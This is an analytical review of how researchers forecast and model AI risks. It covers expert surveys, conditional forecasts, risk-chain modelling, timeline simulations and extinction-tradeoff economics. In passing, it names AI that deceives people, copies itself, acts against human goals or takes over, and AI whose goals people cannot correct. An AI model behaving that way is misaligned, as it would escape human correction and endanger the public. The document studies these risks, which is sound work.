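For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey followed the Delphi method, so the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. It covered 24 risks, from discriminatory decisions to AI-designed weapons. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so 34 people judged environmental harm and 163 judged the lack of transparency in AI systems.

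For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments keep their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

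Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigation, the average estimate was above 10 per cent for five risks and below 5 per cent for none. The table shows some of the leading risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the AI's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems.

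| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation | Fall in points | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 45% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 45% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 40% |
| AI acting against human goals | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 45% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 60% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10 per cent were environmental harm, at 12, and inequality and unemployment, at 11.

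The same people judged both scenarios, so a person's pessimism affects both figures and partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the largest falls were among the largest risks. These risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or a high figure may have more room to fall. Measuring the falls proportionally allows for the last reason, and by that measure only competitive dynamics stands out.

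The cause of the falls is much harder to identify. The experts read only one sentence about pragmatic mitigation. The team kept it short because a figure such as a share of GDP might have anchored the experts' answers. One expert may have pictured safety tests before release and another a treaty between the United States and China. A government can learn from the table that specialists expect some set of affordable measures to nearly halve several risks, but not which measures would do so.

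### What does a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe mean here?

Saeri and colleagues report that 18 risks each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but they warn against concluding that one is almost certain, because they didn't ask how likely it was that at least one would happen. If the 18 risks were independent, that chance would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. If they all led to the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the figure for the largest single risk. With pragmatic mitigation, the same calculation gives 71 per cent if all 24 risks are independent and have a 5 per cent chance each, and 12 per cent if they overlap completely. Mitigation might therefore reduce the total risk by almost half or by much less.

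The risks overlap to some extent. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, as the team acknowledges. Competitive dynamics could hardly kill a million people except through another risk on the list, such as an unsafe system released in a hurry.

The threshold also combines very different events. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, a million deaths would be a loss of $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold. Two experts might both give cyberattacks a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, one because she expects an expensive failure of payment systems and the other because he expects hospitals and power stations to fail for months. Their answers would look the same in the survey.

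The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The next level down still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected losses of $50 billion had no correct level to choose. If an expert added up losses over the five years, ordinary fraud of $20 billion a year would reach the $100 billion threshold.

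MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for general readers, notes that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most risk frameworks. Two of the frameworks Saeri and colleagues cite come from dam safety, where an engineer knows which dam might fail and who lives below it. The same limit is difficult to apply to a figure that could refer to a financial loss or a million deaths.

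Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but they used a different threshold, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. They also asked different people. Saeri and colleagues' experts had no record as forecasters, and many had chosen to work on the risks they were rating. Those who agreed to take part may also have been more worried than their colleagues. The experts' answers are good evidence that specialists consider these risks serious, but much weaker evidence of how large the risks are.

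### Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI

A scenario of a few sentences can still be much more specific than "business as usual". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and in the rapid scenario it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the American economy both overall and if each scenario came true.

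The 69 economists gave slow progress a probability of 39 per cent, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. Their median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s was 2.5 per cent overall and 3.5 per cent after rapid progress. The AI specialists forecast 5.3 per cent growth after rapid progress. The economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 per cent in early 2026 to 59.2 per cent in 2050 after slow progress, or to 55 per cent after rapid progress.

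Karger and colleagues use the difference between 55 and 59.2 per cent to estimate that AI would take about 10 million people out of the labour force. But they point out that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from a slow one in other ways too. Someone asked to imagine rapid progress may also imagine more investment, weaker regulation and no war over Taiwan. Conditional forecasts include the influence of all these factors, so the difference between two forecasts is not necessarily a scenario effect, which would hold the other factors equal.

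Separating the pace of AI from its effects shows what forecasters disagree about. Suppose three economists all expect 2 per cent growth without rapid AI progress. Anna gives rapid progress a 50 per cent chance and expects 4 per cent growth if it happens, so she forecasts 3 per cent overall. Ben expects the same growth if it happens but puts the chance at 10 per cent, so he forecasts 2.2 per cent. Carla agrees with Anna about the chance but expects 8 per cent growth, so she forecasts 5 per cent. Anna and Ben disagree about the pace of AI, while Anna and Carla disagree about its effect on the economy. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts was about the economic effect, contrary to the view of another researcher, Tom Cunningham.

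That finding covers growth and employment, and it may not apply to catastrophes. It also depends on how the scenarios divide up the future. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticizes another of the institute's surveys for offering the same three speeds of AI progress without a "none of these" option. The institute told respondents to pick the closest match, so anyone who expected less progress than in the slow scenario had to choose it. The slow scenario's probability therefore includes futures in which AI barely improves.

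The survey *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Replacing one expert with another could therefore change a forecast considerably, even though few experts were sure of their answers.

Some conditional forecasts concern a catastrophe. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting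 biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the panel considered thirteen such abilities. If the yearly chances stayed constant for thirty years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 9 per cent at the lower rate and 36 per cent at the higher one.

Researchers can later check whether an AI system has reached a stated test score, whereas "moderate progress" is much harder to check. METR (2025) also used this approach, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI research would accelerate after various hypothetical test results. Samples in such studies are often small. For a workshop by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, about twenty people forecast risks across four scenarios for 2030, but only five or six answered each question. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless recommend asking more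 conditional questions, including about investment and diplomacy.

A large effect in one test may imply a much smaller change in the final risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether LLMs help people do laboratory work. They thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. This makes sense if a quarter of the risk comes from people who need that help, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than biosecurity and virology experts did, which is another reason for caution about surveys of specialists.

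### Tracing a path from hazard to harm

The forecasters had to judge in their heads how much of the risk depended on laboratory skill. Risk modellers try to write such judgements down. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a proposal published in December 2025, defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from one hazard to one harm. The modeller names the hazard, the conditions it needs, the events in between, the safeguards that could stop them, and the final harm. In this field, a "scenario" is therefore much narrower than a set of assumptions about the whole world.

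Engineers in older industries usually combine two diagrams. An event tree starts from the hazard and branches forward at each point where a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree starts from one failure and works backward to its causes. In a model of an attack on a company's computers, the event tree would have a branch for "backups fail", and the fault tree would trace that failure to causes such as untested backups.

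*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the same month, describes quantitative modelling of AI risk as still at an early stage. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the method has six steps and breaks each scenario into the frequency of the first event, the chance that the chain of events runs to completion, and the size of the harm. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cybercrime and models how AI could change the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage.

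Suppose criminals break into ports' computers, lock them and demand a ransom. The figures here are invented, and each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding.

| Component | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of spreading undetected | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
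| Chance that backups fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Loss per successful attack | $10 million | $12 million | 1.2 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$60 million** | **$432 million** | **7.2** |

AI at most doubles any one component, but together the changes multiply the loss by seven. More frequent attempts contribute the most to this increase. However, the best defence may be to improve backups, even though AI has no effect on whether they fail. If the ports reduced the chance of backup failure from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss with AI would fall to $86 million.

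Errors multiply, as they do with flood losses, so overestimating each of the six components by half makes the answer eleven times too high. Treating the steps as unrelated causes another error. Suppose half of the groups are experts, with a 0.35 chance of breaking in and a 0.5 chance of then spreading undetected, while the rest are beginners, with chances of 0.05 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.3, as in the column without AI, but the average chance of passing both steps is 0.09 instead of 0.06, and the expected loss is $90 million instead of $60 million. Modellers can handle this with a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of an event depends on other factors, such as the attacker's skill.

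A chain suits ransomware well because an attack has a clear start, a limited number of steps and past cases from which to estimate them. The gradual loss of control in the British Transformation Economy scenario is much harder to model this way, because no single event starts it, and voters and companies could reverse or speed up each step in response to the last.

### Dark speculation

A modeller can only estimate a chain of events that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main obstacle to estimating AI catastrophes. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. To move events out of the last group, they propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate each scenario's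 probability and cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process repeats.

They base their approach on terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government's terrorism insurance programme gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and specified the hour, the amount of explosive and the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. They could not work these out from past claims, but each company could use the scenario's details to look up which of its customers were in the path of the dust.

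To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to time *t*:

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*),

where N(*t*) is the random number of catastrophes by that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes occur at a constant average rate and their sizes are independent, so the expected loss is the rate times the average loss times the number of years.

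Suppose the writers describe an attack in which AI agents shut down the control systems of several ports at once, and the underwriters judge that this would happen once in fifty years on average and cost $5 billion. The expected cost would then be $100 million a year, or $3 billion over thirty years, whereas an analyst who relied only on past losses would put it at zero. Even at the underwriters' rate, there would be a 55 per cent chance of no such attack in those thirty years.

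Carpenter and colleagues argue that the scenario writers and the underwriters should work independently. This is sensible, since a vivid story tends to seem more likely than it is, and its writers may want it to be taken seriously. But the total estimated risk could still rise just because the writers produced more scenarios. If they wrote five versions of the port attack and the underwriters gave each a rate of once in fifty years without noticing that they overlapped, the combined rate would be once in ten years. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to lower some estimates, because underwriters can assign very low probabilities to implausible stories that would otherwise frighten people. Their argument that the process works better than relying on past events depends on a mathematical model that makes assumptions about the cost of producing scenarios. The underwriters would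 have no more claims data on an unprecedented AI disaster than anyone else.

### Simulating the speed of AI progress

Neither the ransomware model nor the port attack includes a date by which AI would become that capable. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has a model that estimates dates but not harm. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

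The model projects the growth of computing power and human research labour, and expresses AI progress as "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. To estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, the group uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. It chooses a task length that would be enough and estimates how fast the length AI can handle is growing. In the model, AI also speeds up its own development as it takes over more of the programming.

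AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why two of the group's members moved their forecasts earlier within three months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added data from three new models. Both lowered their estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

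The update doesn't break down how much each change contributed, but a simple extrapolation gives some idea. It assumes that AI can now complete one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and that a year of work is 2,000 hours. The table shows the time until AI can complete tasks of the required length at the same success rate.

| Required task length | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
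|---|---|---|
| Three years | 69 months | 50 months |
| One year | 60 months | 44 months |

Faster doubling saves 16 to 19 months, while cutting the required length by two thirds saves only 6 to 9 months, because it removes fewer than two of about twelve doublings. The two forecasters' results fit this, since Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's even though the update mentions no change to Lifland's required length.

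They use the same model, but their medians remain about two years apart because they put different judgements into it. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that the group may become less confident about the milestone's date if it appears further away, partly because computing power and human labour grow more slowly further into the future. A decade of delay is therefore easier to imagine in the model than a decade of acceleration.

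By August 2026 the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The group had also added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up work and on AI companies' revenue. It has good reason to want other evidence, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, far short of the year that Kokotajlo thinks is necessary. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one of METR's researchers has published a simplified version of the model.

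*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presents an earlier model of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. Tom Davidson, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to all of them. His median estimate was about three years. In the model, as AI takes over more research on chips and algorithms, effective compute grows faster, which brings further automation sooner.

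Davidson's results were most sensitive to the effective compute needed to train an AI that could do all tasks, and to how much less would be enough for 20 per cent of them. His best guess for the second was a factor of about 10,000. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, AI would cross that gap in four years, compared with two years for a factor of 100. No experiment had measured either quantity, so he gave both wide ranges, which would itself have made the results appear more sensitive to them.

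### Which drivers matter most?

| Source | Outcome measure | Most influential drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Tested only mitigation as a whole |
| Karger and colleagues | US growth and employment to 2050 | What capable AI does to the economy, more than how fast it arrives |
| Epidemic forecasts | Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic | AI's abilities in biology, which raise it up to fivefold |
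| Ransomware example | Expected yearly loss | Frequency of attempts |
| AI Futures Project | Date of an automated coder | Doubling time of task length, then the length required |
| Davidson | Years from partial to full automation | Computing needed for full automation, and the gap before it |

The simulations are almost entirely about the pace of AI progress and stop where the economists' main disagreement begins, so the simulations and the economists' answers conflict less than they seem to. Even if the AI Futures Project predicted perfectly when the automated coder would arrive, Anna and Carla would still disagree about what it would do to growth, and the ports still wouldn't know how often their backups would fail.

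The Delphi study answers a different question, because it ranks risks by their expected severity rather than drivers by their influence. Suppose weapons have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with weak safeguards and 18 per cent with strong ones, while fraud has 8 per cent and 1 per cent. Weapons are the more severe risk in both cases, but strong safeguards lower the risk from fraud by seven percentage points and the risk from weapons by only two.

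The list also mixes causes with outcomes. Competitive dynamics and governance failure drive most of the other risks, yet experts rated them as separate risks. An expert who thinks that a race between companies would greatly increase the chance of an AI-designed weapon can give both a high score but has no way to record the connection between them.

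## What would a full long-range projection of AI risk require?

A full projection would have to include the links between risks that the MIT survey left out. The analyst would choose an outcome measure and a horizon, give each driver a range of values, connect the drivers in more than one model, and run the models on many combinations of those values. She would then rank the drivers, search for the conditions that lead to disaster, and choose signposts to watch. Flood and climate researchers have done all of this, though seldom in a single study. AI researchers have got much further with the early steps than the later ones.

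### An outcome, a date and a list of drivers

The outcome measure has to mean the same thing in every run, but AI researchers don't agree on one. The death toll that counted as a catastrophe was 800 times as high in the forecasting tournaments as in the MIT survey. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. The disruption criterion would be hard to put into a model, because two analysts could disagree about whether the same run met it.

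Counting events also works better for sudden disasters than for gradual ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts sudden, decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms from AI compound over time. An accumulative catastrophe may have no date on which it happened, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of one by 2050. An analyst could instead track a condition, such as how many important decisions people can still reverse, but would first need a way to measure it.

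There are many lists of drivers. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, describes a study of European competition law in which five drivers produced 486 combinations. That was too many to judge by hand, so the researchers assessed the law against each driver separately. Kilian's survey of AI futures had 14 drivers, which produce 15,116,544 combinations.

Considering drivers one at a time hides how they interact. In an example from Convergence Analysis, someone might generally prefer human-level AI to arrive in twenty years instead of five, but prefer five if making it safe turns out to be easy. A computer could easily run a small model on fifteen million combinations of driver values. Kilian's team had no such model, and used experts' forecasts to decide which values belong together.

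Finding ranges for the drivers is harder than finding the drivers themselves. Some models of AI progress start from the computing capacity of the human brain, and Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of this capacity differ by orders of magnitude. If an analyst enters the full range, this one quantity may dominate her ranking of drivers, but she has to justify any narrower range.

### Two models of the same risk

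Climate researchers could compare six integrated assessment models. Sarma and colleagues write that AI forecasts based on computing power rest on a few models, mostly built by single teams or individuals, and that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. They recommend building competing models with a different structure. An invented example shows why adding a model with a different structure can matter more than running the first one another million times.

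In model A, advanced AI is a standing danger, like a stock of nuclear weapons. Each year carries the same chance *h* of catastrophe, 0.1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 0.5 per cent if it is fast. Over *T* years,

risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

In model B, the danger lies in a single transition to AI that surpasses people. The transition carries a 10 per cent risk whenever it happens, and the pace of progress only affects the date:

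risk = 0.10 × chance that the transition has happened by year *T*.

That chance is 30 per cent within 25 years if progress is slow and 90 per cent if it is fast. Within 75 years it is 95 per cent either way. The last row of the table shows the results with added safeguards that halve the yearly chance in A and the transition risk in B.

| Case | A, 25 years | B, 25 years | A, 75 years | B, 75 years |
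|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 11.8% | 9% | 31.3% | 9.5% |
| Slow progress | 2.5% | 3% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| Fast progress with safeguards | 6.1% | 4.5% | 17.1% | 4.75% |

Over 25 years, the choice between models A and B hardly affects whether slower progress would reduce the risk. Over 75 years, slower progress removes more than three quarters of the risk in model A but none in model B, where it only postpones the danger.

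The relative importance of the drivers also changes with the horizon. If the four cases without safeguards count equally, the pace of progress accounts for 94 per cent of the variance at 25 years and the choice of model for 2 per cent. At 75 years, pace accounts for 38 per cent, the choice of model for 25 per cent, and the interaction between them for 38 per cent. An analyst with only model A would have attributed all the variance to pace at both dates.

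A small change in the risk limit would change the results of a search for failures. Suppose a government can accept a 75-year risk of up to 10 per cent. Without safeguards, only the case of fast progress in model A exceeds that limit, so slowing progress seems to be enough. If the limit is 9 per cent, both cases in model B exceed it too, and slowing progress is enough only if model A is right.

Safeguards lower the risk in both models, but slow progress has the better worst case. It never leaves more than a 9.5 per cent risk, whereas fast progress with safeguards leaves 17.1 per cent in A. Slow progress also has the smaller maximum regret, at 4.75 percentage points against 9.9. A government that could do both would have no reason to choose between them except cost.

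Delay can reduce the risk in model B if people use the time to make the transition safer, but other dangers continue in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, to be about 1 in 1,000 per century from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes. At those rates, a ten-year delay adds about 0.01 percentage points of risk, which safety work would offset by lowering the transition risk from 10 to 9.99 per cent. These figures leave out engineered pandemics, which could change the result if they are likely enough and if advanced AI would help prevent them.

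Waiting to see which model is right would not help much. Someone who began undecided and then saw 25 years of fast progress without a catastrophe should still give model A a 49 per cent chance. Whether the danger ends after the transition would be a better test, but by then the decision about pace would already have been made.

The later steps need a model that projects harm. The simulations by the AI Futures Project and Tom Davidson project the dates and speed of AI progress, so an analyst could use scenario discovery on them to find the conditions for an early automated coder, but not those for a catastrophe.

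### Combining AI with other disasters

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a 2024 paper by two researchers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, attempts a longer projection, covering the fifty years to 2075. It begins with five stories: runaway AI, a climate cataclysm, a world war, escaped synthetic organisms, and a long boom that ends in collapse. It then extends past trends in 19 indicators, such as world GDP and trade, and changes their growth rates to fit each story. A "high" impact changes a growth rate by 50 per cent and a "medium" one by 30 per cent. The paper models shocks on the Great Depression, with effects that last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years.

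They then combined the stories, first a few at a time and then all together in a "monster" scenario. In these scenarios, the world economy recovers within 25 years of a single disaster, and runaway AI on its own raises GDP. When several disasters strike close together around mid-century, the economy has not recovered by 2075.

The lack of recovery in the second result largely follows from how the researchers set up the combinations. In the single-disaster scenarios, growth usually slows, but for combinations they made growth negative and allowed only a minimal rebound before 2075, to represent the effect of several crises at once. The monster scenario also multiplies the damage by 1.1 to 1.3.

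The study gives different figures for how many disasters it takes to cause severe effects. It takes five to seven if two disasters do twice the damage of one. The abstract gives three to five with a modest interaction between disasters, and the conclusion gives "two or more". A calculation shows why the number varies so much. Suppose one disaster cuts the world's output by a tenth, and a loss of half counts as severe.

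| Each further disaster does | Disasters needed for a loss of half |
|---|---|
| the same damage as the one before | 5 |
| 1.1 times as much | 5 |
| 1.3 times as much | 4 |
| twice as much | 3 |

Nobody has observed a world war during a climate cataclysm with AI out of control, so the multiplier for how these crises interact has to come from judgement. The study would be more useful if it instead calculated how large that multiplier must be before recovery fails. Historians and economists could then argue about whether past crises ever amplified one another that much.

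The study goes beyond its model when it describes some results as a path towards extinction. The researchers calculated only economic growth and decline, and left deaths for later work. They acknowledge that even the monster scenario doesn't lead to extinction. The runaway AI scenario also suggests that GDP is a poor measure of outcomes, since it rises while people lose control of their main institutions.

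### How much risk is faster growth worth?

If a projection includes AI's benefits as well as its dangers, its conclusion depends on how the analyst weighs them. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what chance of extinction a well-meaning planner would accept in return for rapid growth. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year while people make the main decisions. If AI takes over those decisions, growth might reach 30 per cent a year, but AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

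They divide the probability of extinction into four parts: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or they are good at first but nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the total is 19 per cent. If they are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 20 per cent. The totals are almost the same, but the two cases imply different priorities. In the first, ensuring good goals at the start or ensuring that people can correct them later would each reduce the total to 12.5 per cent. In the second, ensuring good goals at the start would reduce it only to 15 per cent, while ensuring that people can correct them later would reduce it to 9 per cent. Growiec and Prettner made up these values because they know of no survey in which experts estimated the four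 probabilities.

For the planner's choice, they measure the value of consumption C by

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ),

where θ is risk aversion. At θ = 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C. Extinction has a value of zero, and the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. The table gives the largest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept, and separately the earliest date at which certain extinction would be an acceptable price for the growth that came before it.

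| Risk aversion θ | Largest chance of immediate extinction | Earliest certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Raising θ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable chance by a factor of about 160. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so a planner can always gain more from growth. At 1.5, the value of consumption cannot exceed 2. The results imply that people today have about 1.99. Even unlimited wealth would add less than half a per cent, so a sensible planner would risk little for it.

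The figure of 1.99 depends on the assumed present level of consumption, which the formula measures as a multiple of subsistence. The published results fit a multiple of about 47,000, which would be right for someone who consumes $47,000 a year and could survive on $1. If the multiple were 50, the same formulas would give acceptable chances of about 68, 9 and 1 per cent. Risk aversion would still matter a great deal, but a planner with θ = 1.5 would accept a risk thirty times as large as the one in the table.

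Growiec and Prettner regard values above 1 as realistic because most estimates from individual behaviour are in that range. They concede that nobody knows whether such estimates apply to humanity's survival. They also point out that a few political leaders or company heads may make the actual decision and may tolerate far more risk than most people.

The timing of the danger matters here, as it did in models A and B. With θ = 1, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 1 per cent raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 34 to 69 per cent, because a more patient planner cares more about the rich future that might follow. But the planner also becomes more cautious about delayed extinction, and the earliest acceptable date of certain extinction moves from 30 years away to 85.

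Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Even at θ = 1, with a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a later failure, the planner in their model would give up at least a tenth of consumption every year to remove the danger. This estimate measures how much the planner values complete safety. It doesn't show that research could achieve it for that amount, or at all.

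### No tested link from capability to harm

Winsemius and colleagues could check their flood model against past losses, because floods happen every year. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI risk research lacks models with tested parameters that connect AI's abilities to changes in society. Even the first link, from AI's abilities to its effect on people's work, is uncertain. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's tools, but nobody would have expected the slowdown from the programming benchmarks of that time.

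Causal diagrams can partly substitute for a full projection. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* draws simple causal pathways from a source of risk to a harm. Convergence Analysis describes a larger diagram by Clarke and colleagues, with 26 factors that influence the chance of an existential catastrophe, each influenced by further factors. An analyst can represent a policy as a change to one factor and follow its effects. But Convergence Analysis considers the method fragile, since a causal diagram is unlikely to capture events that are complex and unprecedented.

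A modeller could test the link on smaller harms. Fraud and cyberattacks already cause measurable losses, so a model's predictions about them could be checked within a year. This would be progress for those risks. It would provide less evidence about an AI takeover, just as predicting minor floods well wouldn't prove that a model can predict the collapse of an ice sheet.

### Projections that change what they predict

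People also react to projections. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent to AI and alert regulators, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry adopted it as a timetable, and Gordon Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep that pace.

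In Model A, publishing a projection could change the risk substantially. Suppose analysts publish the 75-year risk of 31.3 per cent under fast progress, and alarmed governments slow AI down after 25 years. The 75-year risk falls to 16.1 per cent. If analysts instead publish the reassuring 7.2 per cent for slow progress, and companies treat it as permission to speed up after 25 years, the risk rises to 24.1 per cent. Each projection was correct for its own scenario but misleading about the risk after publication, because people reacted to it by changing the pace of progress.

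One reply is to treat the reaction as a driver with its own range and run the model with and without it. This works better for scenarios than for forecasts, since a scenario is only meant to show what follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't show the analyst which reaction to expect. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social circles, so their errors may run in the same direction. Two models from those circles might agree for reasons unrelated to AI.

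### Drivers that move within months

A long-range projection takes time to build, and some of its inputs may be out of date before it is published. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that leading AI systems performed well below expert level on FrontierMath. By September, as QbitAI reported, GPT-6 Astra had solved almost all of that benchmark's hardest problems.

This is a stronger objection to a projection for 2030 than to one for 2100. In model B, a surprise about the pace of progress changes the 25-year risk by a factor of three but doesn't change the 75-year risk, though in model A it changes the risk at every horizon. An analyst can also separate drivers that move quickly, such as AI's performance on software tasks, from those that move slowly, such as treaties and the capacity of regulators, and update only the fast-moving ones when there is news. That requires a model simple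 enough to rerun in a day, which is one reason to prefer a small model to a comprehensive one.

### Using forecasts to organise scenarios

Given these obstacles, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise plans around a single date. (AI models wrote most of the first draft of their RAND report, which the human authors directed, checked and revised.) Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether a contingency is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, and Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat the early arrival of human-level AI the same way.

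Some people defend such preparation by saying that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument but warn that it could justify almost any precaution. Premature rules may protect large companies from new competitors and prevent useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that never happened. Sarma and colleagues therefore prioritize what would be useful on any timetable, such as officials with technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems independently.

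For everything else, they recommend triggers for officials to reconsider their assumptions. Two examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on slow-progress scenarios. The right evidence to act on depends on the policy. Security measures should take effect when a system first shows a dangerous ability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it. Policies for workers can take effect after actual job losses, provided that governments have already built the benefit and retraining systems.

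The same report warns against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance and then argue about what it means when AI crosses it. The warning is reasonable, but following it means giving up part of what made adaptive plans work for water. The Inland Empire's agency had decided beforehand what it would do if its reserves ran low, whereas a trigger that only starts a discussion delays any protection until the discussion ends.

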